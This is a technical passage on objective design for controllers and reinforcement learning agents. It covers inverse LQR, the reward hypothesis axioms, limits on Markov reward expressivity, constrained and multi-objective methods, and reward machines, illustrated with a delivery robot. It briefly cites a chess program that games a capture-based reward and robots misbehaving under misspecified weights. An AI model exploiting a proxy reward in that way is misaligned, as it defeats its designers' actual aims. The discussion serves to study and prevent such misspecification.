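One can also start with a controller and look for the costs that would make it optimal. Bellman and Kalaba (1963) posed this problem in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* for a known optimal policy and known constraints, and solved it in some simple cases. According to Li, Yao and Hu (2018) in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, Rudolf Kalman introduced the linear quadratic version in 1964, with a condition that identifies the optimal controllers for single-input systems.

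In the doorway example, the condition comes from solving the gain formulas for the weights, which gives q = rk₁² and p = r(k₂² − 2k₁), where k₁ and k₂ are the gains on position and velocity. If k₂² is less than 2k₁, the velocity weight is negative, so the cost would decrease with speed. The condition k₂² ≥ 2k₁ is the same as a damping ratio of at least 0.707. A controller with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.2 carries the robot 73 cm past the line and then swings it back and forth. It fails the condition, so it isn't optimal for any quadratic cost of the standard form.

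It becomes optimal as soon as the cost may include a *cross term*, a product of state and control. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved that every linear system whose feedback depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost with such a term. If the cost may also include derivatives of the control, the result extends to controllers with internal memory. Hespanha's rewritten cost suggests a short way to see why the basic result holds. Take any gains K and define the cost as

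∫₀^∞ (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx) dt

This expands to a quadratic cost with a cross term. It is zero when u = −Kx and positive for any other control, so the chosen controller is optimal. For the swinging robot, the integrand is (u + x + 0.2v)², which penalises any departure from the poor control law u = −x − 0.2v. The same construction also works for gains that accelerate the robot through the doorway and down the hall.

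Optimality for some quadratic cost is therefore evidence of a linear controller's quality only once someone has justified that cost.

Different costs can also lead to the same controller. Doubling every weight leaves the controller unchanged, and so does adding a multiple of the product xv to the doorway cost. This product is half the rate of change of x², so its integral depends only on where the robot starts and finishes, even though it looks like a reward for moving towards the line. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two integral costs to yield the same feedback law when the dynamics are fixed. Watching a controller therefore can't reveal a unique cost, and the same problem arises when the behaviour comes from people.

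Li and colleagues studied the inverse problem for tasks of fixed duration. They excluded cross terms from the cost because they thought the standard form, which has none, was more meaningful in practice. Under this restriction, some controllers can't be reproduced exactly by any allowed cost, and for those the method finds the cost that fits best. Even an exact match doesn't show that anyone wanted the behaviour.

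### Are the weights only tuning knobs?

Many engineers treat Q and R as parameters to adjust until the machine behaves well. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether q = 100 is the correct value of a metre squared. Hespanha's lectures contain both this view and its rival. They define the controlled outputs as the signals one would like to make small, but a margin note advises treating them as design parameters.

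The doorway example supports the engineers' view, because the velocity weight improved the robot's behaviour even though nobody objected to its speed. LQR also has advantages that don't depend on what the weights mean. Hespanha shows that, with no cross term, a single input and full measurement of the state, the controlled system stays stable if its response to the controls is any amount stronger than expected, or weaker by up to half. It also tolerates timing errors that shift the phase by up to 60 degrees.

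*Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* compares two missile autopilots with almost the same dominant response. The one designed by choosing the speed and damping directly tolerates a 14-fold increase in gain, while the LQR version tolerates any increase but needs an extra measurement. An engineer could reasonably use LQR for this benefit alone. However, adding terms to the cost can reduce this tolerance. When Hespanha penalises the rate of change of torque in an aircraft's roll control, the cost acquires a cross term and the safety margins become very small.

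A heating example in the same textbook chapter is harder to reconcile with the view of weights as knobs. One heater serves two parts of a house, roughly downstairs and upstairs, and can't hold both at the desired temperature. The cost contains (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are the two temperature errors, and the chapter suggests making c₁ much larger by day and c₂ much larger by night. Whoever sets these weights decides whose room is comfortable. With an effort weight of 0.1, giving all the weight to downstairs produces gains of 9.1 and 0.7, and giving it all to upstairs produces 1.7 and 3.1. Simulation can show the temperatures in both parts of the house under each setting, but someone who sleeps upstairs and someone who works downstairs could disagree about which setting is better.

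When c₁ = c₂, this cost function assigns no temperature cost to a house that is three degrees too warm downstairs and three degrees too cold upstairs, because the errors cancel before they are squared. Squaring each error before weighting and adding them would prevent this.

Engineers who tune Q and R by simulation still need an objective. When they keep the gains that best meet the specifications, the specifications are the objective that selects the controller, and Q and R are a way of generating candidates. In *Linear Quadratic Optimal Control*, Chen lists among the method's attractions that LQR makes performance explicit, in contrast to setting a system's response by hand, because the designer defines an index in advance. This treats defining an index as the same thing as defining good performance, but after a few rounds of retuning the index may not match anyone's idea of good performance.

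Tuning works well at the doorway because the regulator is linear. A robot that starts two metres away instead of one makes the same movement at twice the scale and overshoots by 8.6 cm instead of 4.3, so a designer who has watched one stop from rest can predict the others. The movements of an MPC controller with limits and a penalty for close passes don't scale this way. The controller applies its weights to every arrangement of people it meets, including ones that no engineer has simulated, and in those cases the weights determine how much danger the robot accepts to save a second.

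## What a reward in a Markov decision process can express

The doorway robot crossed its line partly because a squared distance is the same on both sides of the line. In a Markov decision process, the reward can be any function of the current state, the action and the next state, so the designer can penalise a centimetre past the line without penalising a centimetre short of it. Such a reward, called a *Markov reward*, cannot depend on anything that happened earlier. Whether a Markov reward can express every aim is a separate question from which numbers to choose, and it arises even when the designer knows exactly what they want.

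Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. According to this hypothesis, we can treat any goal or purpose as the task of maximizing, on average, the total reward an agent receives, where the reward is a single number given at each step. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, supports this with examples: −1 for each step a robot spends in a maze, +1 for each empty can a robot collects, and +1, −1 or 0 for winning, losing or drawing at chess. Such examples make the hypothesis plausible but can't rule out exceptions.

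### Five conditions on the designer's preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which conditions a designer's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to histories. A *history* is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as one crossing of the building. The preferences must satisfy five axioms, four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern.

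*Completeness* requires the designer to prefer one lottery or be indifferent in every pair. Suppose a building manager can't say whether frightening a visitor is worse than delivering medicine late, better, or equally bad. Any reward function assigns a number to both, which fixes a comparison the manager hasn't made.

*Transitivity* rules out cyclic preferences. If the manager prefers the corridor to the lobby, the lobby to the courtyard and the courtyard to the corridor, no scores can match these preferences, because the corridor would have to score higher than itself.

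Under *independence*, anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. More generally, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, where ≽ means "is at least as good as" and p is a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

A common kind of instruction breaks this axiom. Suppose the designer wants deliveries to be as fast as possible while averaging at most half a close encounter each. The corridor takes 70 seconds with no encounters. The lobby takes 40 seconds, but today an encounter there is certain, so it exceeds the limit and the designer prefers the corridor. Choosing between the two routes with equal probability averages 55 seconds and half an encounter. This mixture is within the limit and faster than the corridor alone, so the designer prefers it to the corridor. No reward can reproduce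 both preferences, because if the corridor has a higher expected total than the lobby, it also has a higher one than any mixture of the two. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained Markov decision processes, in which the designer maximises one expected total subject to limits on others.

*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some probability p makes the designer indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Let A be a delivery in 40 seconds, B a delivery in 70 seconds and C a serious injury. The axiom then implies that some chance of injury is small enough to be worth taking to save 30 seconds. A designer who puts safety absolutely first would deny this. Representing that priority exactly takes two numbers, one for injury risk and one for time, with time considered only when the injury risks are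 equal. In a finite problem with known probabilities, a large enough penalty for injury still ranks the policies correctly. How large it must be depends on the smallest difference in injury risk between any two policies, so the designer may need a different penalty for each building.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that these four axioms guarantee a utility function u. The reward for each transition can then be defined as the change in u that it causes. However, this reward may depend on the entire history, so the robot might have to remember everything since it left the dock.

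The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes that dependence. Write t·A for the lottery in which transition t happens first and A follows. For every t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same event before two futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but it can't reverse that difference or create one where there was none. Bowling and colleagues state the condition without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. When γ(t) = 1, an even chance of t·A or B must be as good as an even chance of t·B or A. If t is a ten-second wait for a lift, the designer doesn't mind which of the two futures the wait delays.

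The reward follows in one line. Let B be the empty history, give it a utility of zero, and call the utility of t alone r(t). The condition becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the return, built up one transition at a time, with a Markov reward r and a discount that may vary between transitions. The converse also holds, so a Markov reward with such a discount represents the preferences exactly when they satisfy all five axioms. The preferences determine r up to a positive scale factor, whereas observed behaviour is consistent with a much wider range of rewards.

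Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a closely related result from a simpler condition they call memorylessness, which says that the designer can ignore the past when comparing two futures. Under this condition, each transition has a reward and a positive multiplier on all later rewards. The multiplier can exceed 1, so later rewards could count for more than earlier ones. A plain undiscounted sum requires a stronger axiom. In their example of a preference that violates memorylessness, an agent can reach the same state by two paths and should then go to different places depending on which path it took.

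### A rule about two lifts

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences that make no reference to any particular environment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, instead fixed the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and asked whether a designer could find a reward to convey a given task. They considered three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, such as all those that keep the robot out of the lobby at lunchtime;
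- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories, such as "deliver within 60 seconds, or failing that within 90".

For each kind, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward in some environments. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the position. The acceptable policies are the four that always go north, always go south, always go east or always go west, but no Markov reward makes these the only optimal policies.

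Their smallest case has two states and two actions. Suppose the delivery robot visits an east building and then a west building, and in each it can take the goods lift or the passenger lift. The managers agree that it may use the passenger lift in at most one building. This permits three policies and forbids the fourth, which uses the passenger lift in both.

Let S be the return when the robot uses both goods lifts. Let a be the amount that taking the passenger lift in the east building adds to the return, and let b be the same for the west building. Either may be negative. The permitted policies score S, S + a and S + b, and the forbidden one scores S + a + b. All three permitted policies can be optimal only if they tie, so a and b must both be zero. But then the forbidden policy also scores S. A Markov reward for taking the west lift can't depend on which lift the robot took in the east,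 so it can't make each passenger-lift ride optimal on its own without making the pair optimal too.

Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker "range" criterion, under which permitted policies may differ in score as long as each scores higher than every forbidden policy. A reward of 1 for each goods lift and 0 for each passenger lift meets it, giving the permitted policies scores of 2, 1 and 1 and the forbidden policy a score of 0. The forbidden policy can score below S + a only if b is negative, and below S + b only if a is negative, so any reward that meets the criterion makes using both goods lifts the unique best choice. An optimal robot therefore never uses a passenger lift, even though the managers permit it to use one.

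Adding memory to the state solves the problem without this drawback. The state records whether the robot has already taken a passenger lift on this round, and taking another reduces the reward by 100. The designer can then add the seconds saved to the reward, say 20 in the east building and 30 in the west.

| Lift in east, lift in west | Permitted | Reward of 1 per goods lift | Memory, charge of 100 | Memory, charge of 100, plus seconds saved |
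|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods, goods | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Passenger, goods | Yes | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Goods, passenger | Yes | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Passenger, passenger | No | 0 | −100 | −50 |

With memory of the earlier ride, the three permitted policies earn the same return and the forbidden one earns less. If the reward also accounts for time, the robot uses the passenger lift where it saves more time. The reward is still Markov because the earlier ride is part of the current state.

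The original rule violates temporal γ-indifference. Taken alone, a passenger ride and a goods ride in the west are equally acceptable, so the difference in their utility is zero. After a passenger ride in the east, the difference is positive, and multiplying zero by γ cannot give a positive number. Bowling and colleagues note that a larger state can repair violations of this type. However, one yes-or-no memory can double the number of states, and ten separate ones can multiply it by 1,024.

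### Testing whether a reward exists

Before training anything, a designer can check whether a suitable reward exists. For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that either returns such a reward or reports that there is none.

The algorithm computes how often each policy visits every combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that combination, so it is linear in the unknown rewards. The algorithm then requires all the acceptable policies to have the same return, and that return to exceed every other policy's by at least ε. It uses linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards found with it meet these requirements. In the lift example without memory, ε can't be greater than zero.

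The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so comparing the acceptable policies with all the others would be impractical. The algorithm compares them only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because a series of improvements, each in a single state, can turn any policy into an optimal one. A series that leads from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must include a fringe policy, and fringe policies already score below the acceptable ones.

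The test assumes that the designer knows the environment and can list the acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A company that installs the same robot in 50 buildings may therefore need different rewards in different buildings for the same task.

They also estimated how common the problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Cases with no suitable reward are therefore not rare among randomly drawn sets, but the experiment gives little idea of how often designers encounter them, because designers don't choose acceptable policies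 at random.

### Paying for the desired policy

An easy defense of the reward hypothesis against some of these examples is to give the robot +1 whenever it does what the designer's desired policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. If the policy depends only on the current state, this reward is Markov, and following the policy earns the most reward possible.

To write this reward, however, the designer needs to know the right action in every state, which the optimiser was supposed to find. A program that looked up the action would work just as well. Bowling and colleagues similarly object to defining goals by behaviour, because it leaves the agent nothing to compute except the policy that defined the goal. The construction in the last section, which made the swinging robot optimal by penalising every departure from its own control law, has the same problem.

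The trick also can't express the lift rule, which permits three policies, because it singles out only one. And it fails when the building changes. If the corridor closes for repairs, a robot rewarded for following the old policy still earns +1 for driving toward the closed door, whereas one rewarded for delivery can look for another route. Sutton and Barto make the general point in their chapter that designers should use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it.

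### Discounting is part of the objective

In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the discount γ comes from the preferences, just as the reward r does. In practice, a designer may instead pick a value such as 0.99 because it is customary or makes the computation converge, and that value then determines which policy ranks higher.

Suppose the robot can deliver one parcel now for a reward of 10, or wait for a second parcel and deliver both for 20. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 20 × 0.99ⁿ after a delay of n steps. This is 10.10 for a delay of 68 steps and just under 10 for 69, so the robot delivers one parcel immediately if the delay would be 69 steps or more. The longest delay it accepts, in seconds, therefore depends on the length of a step as well as on γ.

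| γ | Delay at which 10 now beats 20 later | With one step per second | With ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 7 s | 0.7 s |
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 14 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 69 s | 6.9 s |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 693 s | 69.3 s |

If an engineer makes a robot's controller run ten times as fast and leaves the discount factor γ at 0.99, the discount rate per second becomes ten times as high. Keeping the original rate would require raising γ to about 0.999.

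Discounting can also make it optimal to do nothing. Suppose the robot loses 1 for every second before delivery, with γ = 0.99 and one step per second. Every route is now crowded, so a 40-second crossing always includes an encounter halfway, with a penalty of 200. Crossing scores about −197, while standing at the dock for ever scores −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100, so the optimal policy is never to leave. Without discounting, crossing scores −240 and waiting for ever scores −∞. Someone who saw the idle robot might blame the penalty of 200 rather than the discounting, even if avoiding an encounter was worth exactly 200 seconds of delay.

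A constant γ also can't represent some familiar preferences. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who takes the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. A constant discount rules out this reversal because the two payments are always one day apart. Most designers probably wouldn't want a robot to copy it, but the discount can sensibly vary for other reasons. A parcel of ice cream loses value with delay and a parcel of books hardly does, so a single γ would be wrong for at least one of them.

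### "Reward is enough"

In their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder claim that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a kitchen robot that maximised cleanliness would have to learn to see dirt and handle dishes, even if nobody set those abilities as goals. In an interview with AIhub that year, Sutton agreed that it was "not unfair" to read this as a prediction that an agent trying to maximise reward in some general setting would become generally intelligent.

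The reward hypothesis is about whether a reward can express a goal, while *Reward is enough* is about what abilities an agent develops by pursuing one. Critics have objected to both. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) responds directly to *Reward is enough* and disputes its use of a single number, which raises the question of how to combine several aims. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) challenge the older hypothesis. They credit it with organising much of the field's best work, but they think researchers should notice what the five axioms exclude and be open to other ways of describing goals.

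Their main example is completeness. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, and a designer who agrees can't express that view in a reward. The robot must still do something when it reaches the lobby, so a ranking will emerge in its behaviour, but the reward adds a precision that the designer may reject. If two routes have exactly equal scores, making one of them a second faster ranks it above the other. Someone who finds fright and delay hard to compare would not usually think that one second is enough to decide between the routes.

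They also argue that independence excludes goals that are sensitive to risk. Suppose a designer wants predictable deliveries and minimises the average time plus 0.1 times its variance. A certain 40 seconds is better than a certain 70. But an even chance of 40 or 70 has an average of 55 and a variance of 225, so it scores 77.5, and the designer would choose a certain 70 seconds even though the gamble is never slower. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem with a similar variance penalty to a different axiom, temporal γ-indifference, because the best action can depend on earlier rewards. They suggest adding memory to the state. Memory does allow a reward to pick out the best policy in a given environment, but it can't remove the conflict in the delivery example, where nothing happened earlier for the robot to remember.

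It is less clear that any of this counts against *Reward is enough*, because an agent could become very capable by maximising a reward that left out justice altogether. For the same reason, the paper's claim gives a designer no assurance that a reward is the right one. The kitchen robot would learn to see and to handle dishes even if its measure of cleanliness were wrong.

### How many mistakes these limits explain

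For most of the wrong objectives described so far, the designer could have written a correct one in the same form. The robot drove through the crowd because c was 100 when it should have been 1,000. It left the fire door open because the map had no variable for the door. With the right number and the extra variable, an ordinary Markov reward would have expressed both aims. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when this loses the game. There too, a simple reward of +1 for winning would have expressed the aim.

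The limits on expression account for a smaller group of errors. These arise when the designer cares about a sequence of events, an average over many deliveries, the spread of outcomes, or values that cannot be compared with each other. Errors about sequences are probably the most common of these in robotics, because rules such as "at most once" and "not twice in a row" are everyday instructions. Adding memory fixes many of them. If someone can name, after a failure, a Markov reward that would have prevented it, then the limits on expression did not cause the failure.

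Even when all five axioms hold, the theorem guarantees only that a correct reward exists. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for constructing it. The designer ranks every possible transition, both on its own and repeated twice, and then finds, for each one, an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The single transitions give the rewards, and the repeated ones show how much the designer discounts. For a robot with 1,000 possible observations and 10 actions, there are about 20,000 outcomes, and ranking them could take nearly 290,000 comparisons before the designer considers any gambles. In practice, designers instead choose a few features and weights and hope that these agree with the comparisons they never made. Most practical misspecification arises at that step.

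## Combining several aims

Designers usually combine features in a weighted sum, as the delivery robot's designer did with seconds and close passes. They could instead put a limit on one aim, rank the aims in strict order, or write a logical condition that each run must satisfy. These methods can lead to different behaviour even when everyone agrees how fast and how safe each policy is.

Suppose the robot has three policies, and every run under a given policy earns the same scores for speed and safety. Under policy A, the robot races through the lobby and scores (10, 0). Under policy B, it waits until the building is nearly empty and scores (0, 10). Under policy C, it creeps through the lobby, which is slower and still startles a few people, and scores (4, 4).

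| Method | Formula | The designer supplies | Best of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise w₁ × speed + w₂ × safety | An exchange rate | A or B, never C |
| Constraint | Maximise speed subject to safety ≥ d | A threshold | C, if d = 4 |
| Strict priority | Maximise safety, and use speed only to break ties | An order | B |
| Logical specification | Maximise the probability that a run satisfies φ | Conditions that are true or false of a run | C, if φ requires at least 4 on both |

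### What a weighted sum leaves out

Under a weighted sum, A scores 10w₁, B scores 10w₂ and C scores 4(w₁ + w₂). The better of A and B scores at least their average, 5(w₁ + w₂), so C never has the highest score when both weights are positive. If a designer slowly raises the safety weight, the robot switches directly from A to B when w₂ passes w₁.

On a graph of speed against safety, policy C lies below the straight line from A to B. C is still on the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that can't be improved on one aim without a loss on another, but the front curves inward there. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no linear weighting gives such a policy the highest score.

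Somebody could reasonably prefer C to both A and B. C has 6 points less speed than A but 4 points more safety, and 6 points less safety than B but 4 points more speed. The rate at which that person would trade speed for safety depends on how much of each the robot already has, whereas a weighted sum applies the same rate everywhere.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a general version of this limit. Suppose a designer ranks all policies by a rule that combines their expected returns on several rewards. A single Markov reward on the same states can reproduce that ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also does. They require the whole ranking to match, not just the best policy, because algorithms in complex environments rarely find the best policy and have to choose among worse ones.

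### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* has one reward to maximise and one or more cost functions, each with a limit. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the problem with one limit d is

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

"Maximise speed subject to safety of at least 4" has this form with the sign of the safety score reversed. Among the three fixed policies, it selects C. But if the robot may pick a policy at random before each run, it can choose A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Its average speed is then 6, which is faster than C, and its average safety is 4, which meets the limit. This is a compromise only on average, because each run follows either A or B, and people in the lobby during an A run get a safety score of 0.

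Algorithms often handle the limit by turning it into a penalty. They form the *Lagrangian*

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the *multiplier*, is a weight of at least zero. The standard procedure, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, which tends to rise when the policy breaks the limit and fall when it doesn't. The designer no longer has to guess the weight.

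For the robot, the Lagrangian is speed + λ(safety − 4). A scores 10 − 4λ, B scores 6λ and C scores 4. A is best when λ is below 1, and B when it is above 1. At λ = 1 both score 6, which is the average speed of the best mixture, but so does every other mixture of A and B, including A alone. The matching weight therefore gives the right value for the problem without identifying the policy that achieves it.

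Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why this happens so often. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises, so an optimiser given a weighted sum can always return one, even when every such policy is worse than the right mixture. He also found that most learning papers of this type adjust λ more slowly than the policy, which made the policy swing between extremes in his simulation. The policy settled when he adjusted λ faster instead.

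*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored regions and as much time as possible in a region between them. Choosing each move by a coin toss solves the problem. Suppose instead that the agent maximizes a reward, which is 1 per step in the middle region and a fixed weight per step in each monitored region. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the middle as often as it can. If either weight is above 1, it stays forever in the region with the larger weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward.

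Their remedy is to include the multipliers in the state and keep updating them while the agent works. Each multiplier then tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. For the delivery robot, with a step size of 0.05, λ would rise by 0.2 after each A run and fall by 0.3 after each B run, so in the long run the robot would make three A runs for every two B runs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this procedure meets the requirements on average over the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. They tested it on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

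A building manager may not accept a policy that is safe only on average. *Saute RL* (2022) deals with limits that must hold almost surely, meaning with probability 1. If every run must score at least 4 on safety, the robot can't use A at all, and C is the fastest policy left.

C is also the result if the robot is forbidden to randomise. Szepesvári thinks it is hard to get people to accept randomisation in many applications, because it raises questions of accountability when chance decides what a customer sees or how a car drives. But forbidding it makes the problem computationally harder. Deciding whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every large problem.

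### Choosing and measuring the threshold

A constraint replaces the exchange rate with a threshold, which somebody still has to choose. A small change in the threshold can greatly change the result. If the required safety score rises from 4 to 4.1 and the robot can't randomise, C no longer qualifies, and the robot's speed drops from 4 to 0.

The constraint also implies an exchange rate, given by the multiplier λ. In the first dock example, the lobby saved 30 seconds but carried a 0.1 chance of a close encounter. If the managers allow an average of 0.05 encounters per delivery, the robot takes the lobby half the time, and λ is 300 seconds per encounter, the same rate at which the two routes tied before. Managers who would accept 1,000 seconds of delay to prevent one encounter wouldn't want the robot in the lobby at all, but their limit permits encounters that save only 300 seconds each.

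An average also depends on which deliveries it includes. If half the robot's deliveries start somewhere other than the dock and never involve an encounter, the same limit of 0.05 lets it go through the lobby on every delivery from the dock. Szepesvári shows that, in constrained problems generally, the best policy can depend on how often the task starts in each state. By contrast, an ordinary Markov decision process always has a single policy that is best from every starting state.

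Finally, someone has to measure the quantity being limited. Estimating an encounter rate of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 1,900 deliveries. If the robot's sensor misses half of all encounters, it will record a rate of 0.05 in the lobby, and the robot will appear to meet the limit even if it goes through the lobby every time.

### Strict priority

A designer who doesn't want to state any number can put the aims in order. Under a strict priority, also called a *lexicographic* order, policy π₂ is better than π₁ if, for some aim i,

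Jᵢ(π₁) < Jᵢ(π₂), and Jⱼ(π₁) = Jⱼ(π₂) for every aim j ranked above i

The robot chooses B if it puts safety first and A if it puts speed first. Measured or estimated scores almost never tie exactly, so a robot that puts safety first would wait an hour to reduce the chance of an encounter from 0.0010 to 0.0009.

Skalse and Abate show that no single Markov reward can rank all policies as a strict priority among rewards does, except in degenerate cases, such as when two rewards rank every policy alike. A large penalty works for a finite list of policies but fails once policies can randomise, because their risks can then differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

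They also define a more practical rule that combines an order with a threshold. Policies that miss the safety threshold rank by safety alone, and those that meet it rank by speed. With a threshold of 4, the rule selects C from the three fixed policies. If people crowd both routes and no policy reaches 4, the rule still selects the safest one, whereas a plain constraint leaves the problem with no solution.

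### The dispute over a single reward

*Reward is enough* states that one scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and treats methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues argue instead that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They add that weighted sums miss some good compromises and that no scalar can represent a strict priority of one objective over another.

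They also argue on practical grounds that keeping an agent's aims separate lets people see and change its priorities. Such an agent can learn policies for several sets of priorities and switch quickly when priorities change. It can also report which trade-off it made, whereas an agent with one reward can report little more than that its action scored highest. This matters because the engineers of a self-driving car are mostly not ethicists or legal experts, and someone else should decide how to balance travel time against harm. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system computes policies for many possible priorities, selects one and runs it, and an overseer then reviews the outcome and adjusts the choice.

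One reply is that any final choice implies a trade-off, even if nobody wrote it down. Choosing policy C ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the designer's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms that Bowling and colleagues use, a single utility function represents those preferences, though it need not be a weighted sum. For example, scoring each run by the lower of its two scores gives C a 4 and A and B a 0, and C also beats any mixture of A and B. A robot whose state records both running totals can receive this score as a single reward at the end of the run.

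The reply succeeds against the claim that one number can never express the right compromise, except when some aims have strict priority over others. Vamplew and colleagues don't seem to deny that a choice needs a trade-off, since their own cycle uses a utility function to select the policy. The reply doesn't defeat their case for keeping the aims separate until that point, because a manager can't tell from a final reward of 4 whether the robot was slow, dangerous or both. Their claim that a single reward creates unacceptable risks is harder to accept if the risks are attributed to the number of rewards, because a designer can leave the fire door out of a list of aims as easily as out of a sum.

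### Logical specifications and reward machines

A designer can also describe which runs count as successful instead of scoring them. The description is usually a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators for order in time, such as "eventually" and "always", to ordinary logic. The agent then maximises the probability that its run satisfies the formula. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues include such logical goals among the alternatives they want researchers to consider.

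SpectRL, a small temporal language for reinforcement learning, builds formulas from "achieve" a condition, "ensuring" that another condition holds throughout, "or", and a semicolon that means "and then". The robot's task could be

(achieve loaded ; achieve at_office) ensuring clear

This requires the robot to pick up the parcel and then reach the office, staying more than a metre from everyone on the way.

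A *reward machine* converts such a task into rewards. It is a short list of stages, with rules for moving between them:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The robot picks up the parcel | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | The robot reaches the office | Delivered | 1 |
| Empty or carrying | Someone is within a metre | Failed | 0 |

As with the memory in the two-lift example, the reward is Markov once the robot's state includes the current stage.

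The designer needs no exchange rate here, but must still choose thresholds, such as the one-metre limit, and define every condition in terms of what the sensors detect. The formula treats all successful runs as equal, so a delivery in 70 seconds ranks the same as one that takes an hour unless the designer adds a deadline. It also treats all failed runs as equal, so once a close pass has put the robot in the "failed" stage, driving close to five more people does not worsen its result.

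### Refining a specification automatically

A formula can be correct and still give a learner too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that tries to repair such formulas. It breaks a SpectRL formula into a graph of smaller tasks, each requiring the learner to get from one region to another while staying in a safe area. When the learned policy succeeds too rarely on a task, AutoSpec examines recorded runs and tries a series of changes until one works well enough.

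They tested the changes separately in simulated buildings, each designed to contain one particular problem:

| Problem | Change to the specification | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal region includes a blocked room | Shrink the goal to the part that runs have reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path uses a dangerous passage | Remove the passage from the safe area | 30% | 75% |
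| The route is too long for one policy to learn | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from some starting points | Exclude those starting points | 40% | 80% |

A further change adds an alternative route when the direct one is blocked. In a harder test with 100 rooms and a task of several stages, AutoSpec raised the probability of success from near 0% to about 60%. When Ambadkar and colleagues randomised the walls and target regions, the probability rose from about 20% to about 60%, while average computing time increased from about 240 to 390 seconds. Both results are still well below the 99% they had set as the target for each smaller task.

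The results also depended on the learning algorithm. The 60% result came from using DiRL, which explores one part of the graph thoroughly before moving on. With LSTS, which spreads its effort over the whole graph, the robot never completed some of the smaller tasks, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from and couldn't refine those tasks.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec cannot make a task easier by dropping a safety condition. It also means the original formula remains the only standard of success. If the designer defined "clear" as half a metre when people wanted a metre, a run that passes someone at 60 centimetres can satisfy both versions.

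## Rewards that an agent can learn from

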